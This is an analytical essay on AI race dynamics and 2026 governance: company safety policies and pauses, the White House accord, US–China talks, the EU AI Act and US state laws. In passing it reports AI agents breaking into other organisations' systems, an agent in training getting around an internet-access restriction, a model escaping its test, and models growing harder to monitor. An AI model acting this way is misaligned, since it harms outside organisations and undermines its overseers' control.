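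The fourth row draws on an older paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a company may prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster. The more a company gets when a rival wins safely, the less reason it has to take risks to win. A windfall clause, which is a promise by AI companies to share very large profits, could therefore reduce risk before anyone makes the profits, if the companies believe one another's promises.

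More competitors make the race worse, as the fifth row shows. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar result in a working paper described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the total into speed, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Regulators can't simply allow fewer companies, because that would concentrate power over AI even further.

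Developers may also take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race where unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also copied their opponent's earlier behaviour. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that people take such risks even when they aren't reckless by nature.

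Whether a country that is behind its rival will use a risky technology seems to depend on how hostile the two are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the country will wait until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or if it isn't very capable. A capable country facing a bitter enemy may take the risk while it is still behind. Better relations between the United States and China could therefore make AI safer even if neither country learned anything new about safety.

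### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

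The last two rows of the table show why a company might do this. If a company stays at 10 points against one rival, its expected earnings fall by about a fifth, from £33 million to £27 million. The rival also eases off because it no longer has to keep up, and the chance of disaster drops from 33% to 19%. Against two rivals, the company's expected earnings fall by nearly half, from £20 million to £11 million, and the chance of disaster drops only from 40% to 33%. Anthropic has several strong rivals, so a unilateral pause would have cost it a lot and might have achieved little.

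The rewrite still weakened Anthropic's policy. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, and the new version drops the promise to pause in the cases where the company would lose a lot. Anthropic did add public roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about its plans than before, but they have fewer commitments to hold it to.

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1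 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions are evidence that developers can pause despite competition. OpenAI withheld a finished product without being ordered to. But the two-week pause was short, roughly an eighth of the lead over the best open-weight models if they are about four months behind. The longer pause didn't hold OpenAI back for long either, since AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

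Both companies were also responding to incidents that had embarrassed them and exposed them to investigations. A company has less reason to stop when the danger falls mainly on other people or hasn't appeared yet.

In September, Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It included outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

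Evaluators may matter more than declarations of support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, because neither firm knows whether the other has secretly moved ahead. Evaluators whom both firms trust could reduce this suspicion, but only if they are allowed to tell one firm something about the other.

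Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down could look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because the largest developers can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. A government could deal with both problems by setting the limits itself and applying the heaviest duties only to the largest companies.

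### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI, not just systems that surpass people.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in the one-page accord, each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check again, and have an independent board committee review the results. Nobody can enforce these promises, although Trump called them "morally binding".

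In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

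The dates make it possible to check whether the companies are keeping their word, but passing an audit won't prove that a model is safe, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules even if the rules are weak. The companies are writing the minimum standards themselves, and each has a reason to prefer standards that it already meets.

In the race model, the accord helps if it makes every company accept a sacrifice that none would accept alone. Hiring an auditor is a small sacrifice for companies this size. They would give up much more by delaying a model because of what the auditor found, but the accord leaves that decision to each company's own board.

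### The United States and China

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 11 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries are setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

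Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The new understanding covers far more weapons but is harder to hold either country to.

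Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Leaders of both parties in the House wanted Congress to go further. At a summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

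The warning channel is the most useful part of this so far. An AI agent that attacks a foreign network could look like an act of war, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't require either side to slow down or reveal its best models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, though they remained enemies for decades.

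An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing. The centre suspects that serious cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to force political leaders to act. If AGI arrives later, researchers would have more time to invent ways of checking compliance.

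### European law

The EU's AI Act is the strongest binding law so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office began using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been involving their agents, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

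Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models that a company is still testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Even if courts accept this reading, the Commission could act after a dangerous model had escaped from a test, but couldn't require the company to run the test safely.

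Asking questions is also the mildest of the Commission's powers. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Uuk explains that they also worry that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

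The EU has delayed some of the Act's other rules and added a new ban. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, education and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the official reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps that day.

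The postponement is evidence that governments may not use extra time well. The EU set the original deadline in 2024, which gave standards bodies and national governments two years to prepare, but they didn't finish. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies have more reason to prepare this time. But the EU could change the dates again.

### American law

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. California's law on the most capable models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law, also in force since January 2026, deals with present harms. It bans employers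 from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

Washington has mostly argued about whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). His administration also lobbied against individual bills, including one by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

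In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed blocking some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a debate in December, Fiefia said of this idea, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, replied that differing state rules are costly, especially for small companies (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A national law could address both concerns if it were at least as strong as the best state laws.

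The November elections made this more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers of the largest models. The revised bill would set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues add that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

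Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes to the bill by the end of November. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. In early December it was unclear whether the United States would have a federal law on frontier AI before 2029.

### The pacing problem, with numbers

The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law, can leave a new product with no rules or with rules written for an older one. The AI Act has had both problems. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers had to add much of the material on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. CFG complains that the Act took over three years to pass, but also worries that it came too early and could commit Europe to an approach that doesn't suit how AI develops. Passing laws faster shortens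 the time new products go without rules, but may make it more likely that the rules won't fit later products.

The postponement of the high-risk duties gives a sense of the speeds involved. It lasts 16 months for most of these uses. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, 16 months is four doublings:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

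If the length of task that AI systems can do doubles every four months, a system that could do a 16-hour task in August 2026 would be followed by one that could do a 256-hour task, or more than six weeks of full-time work, by December 2027. If the length doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it would rise about fivefold over the same period. At the faster rate, it would double nine times in Fiefia's three years, a 512-fold increase.

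The postponement doesn't necessarily make AI 16 times as dangerous. A program that ranks job applications spends a few seconds on each one, so it doesn't become more likely to reject a qualified applicant because another AI system can now work on a software project for six weeks. The harm from such programs depends mainly on how many employers use them, how biased they are, and whether anyone checks the results. If 50% more employers used equally biased programs, the harm would rise by about 50%. European laws against discrimination also apply during the postponement.

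Longer tasks matter more for AI agents, which can do more damage if they can work alone for longer. A 16-fold increase in task length could raise the risk by more than 16 times if it let agents complete a serious attack without help. But the EU didn't postpone the rules most relevant to those agents, which are the ones for general-purpose models. It delayed the duties that depend least on how fast the best models improve.

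The delay also has a longer-lasting drawback. Legal 500 explains that the rules cover a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, though stricter rules apply to systems used by public authorities. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 may therefore be able to keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. The postponement adds 16 months' worth of such products, and some could still be in use in the 2030s.

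### How quickly governments responded

| Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | the Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| EU gains powers over general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | first formal requests to developers | 22 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July 2026 | voluntary White House accord | 75 days |
| The same disclosure | EU questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | about 3 months |
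| The same disclosure | binding American federal law | none by early December |

Governments sometimes act before incidents occur. California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both came before the attacks of 2026, and legislators passed them largely because they feared what AI might do. But much of what governments did in the second half of 2026 was a response to those attacks. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her technology chief renewed their push for global rules that autumn, and the technology chief cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. The attacks helped change the politics and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. Relying on incidents to prompt regulation works tolerably when the early ones are this mild, but the first serious incident involving an engineered pathogen might be much worse.

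Governments have done worst where they need a new law or a new institution. The EU missed its own deadline for high-risk AI, and Congress has spent more than a year arguing about which state laws to override. Governments have done better where a regulator already has the authority to act. The EU's AI Office took three weeks to start asking questions, and the FTC could open an investigation without waiting for Congress. Neither regulator has yet shown that it can make a large AI company change a product, so "adapting tolerably" is so far a fair description only of how they have started.

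A later arrival of AGI offers some reassurance because legislatures would have more chances to revise their laws. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law could write one and replace it about five times by 2045, but would get only one attempt by 2030. Companies would still be competing throughout those years, and the race model gives little reason to expect that extra time alone would make them more careful. Laws that require incident reporting and allow inspection of models are worth passing early, because legislators could then use evidence of what went wrong under each law when writing the next.
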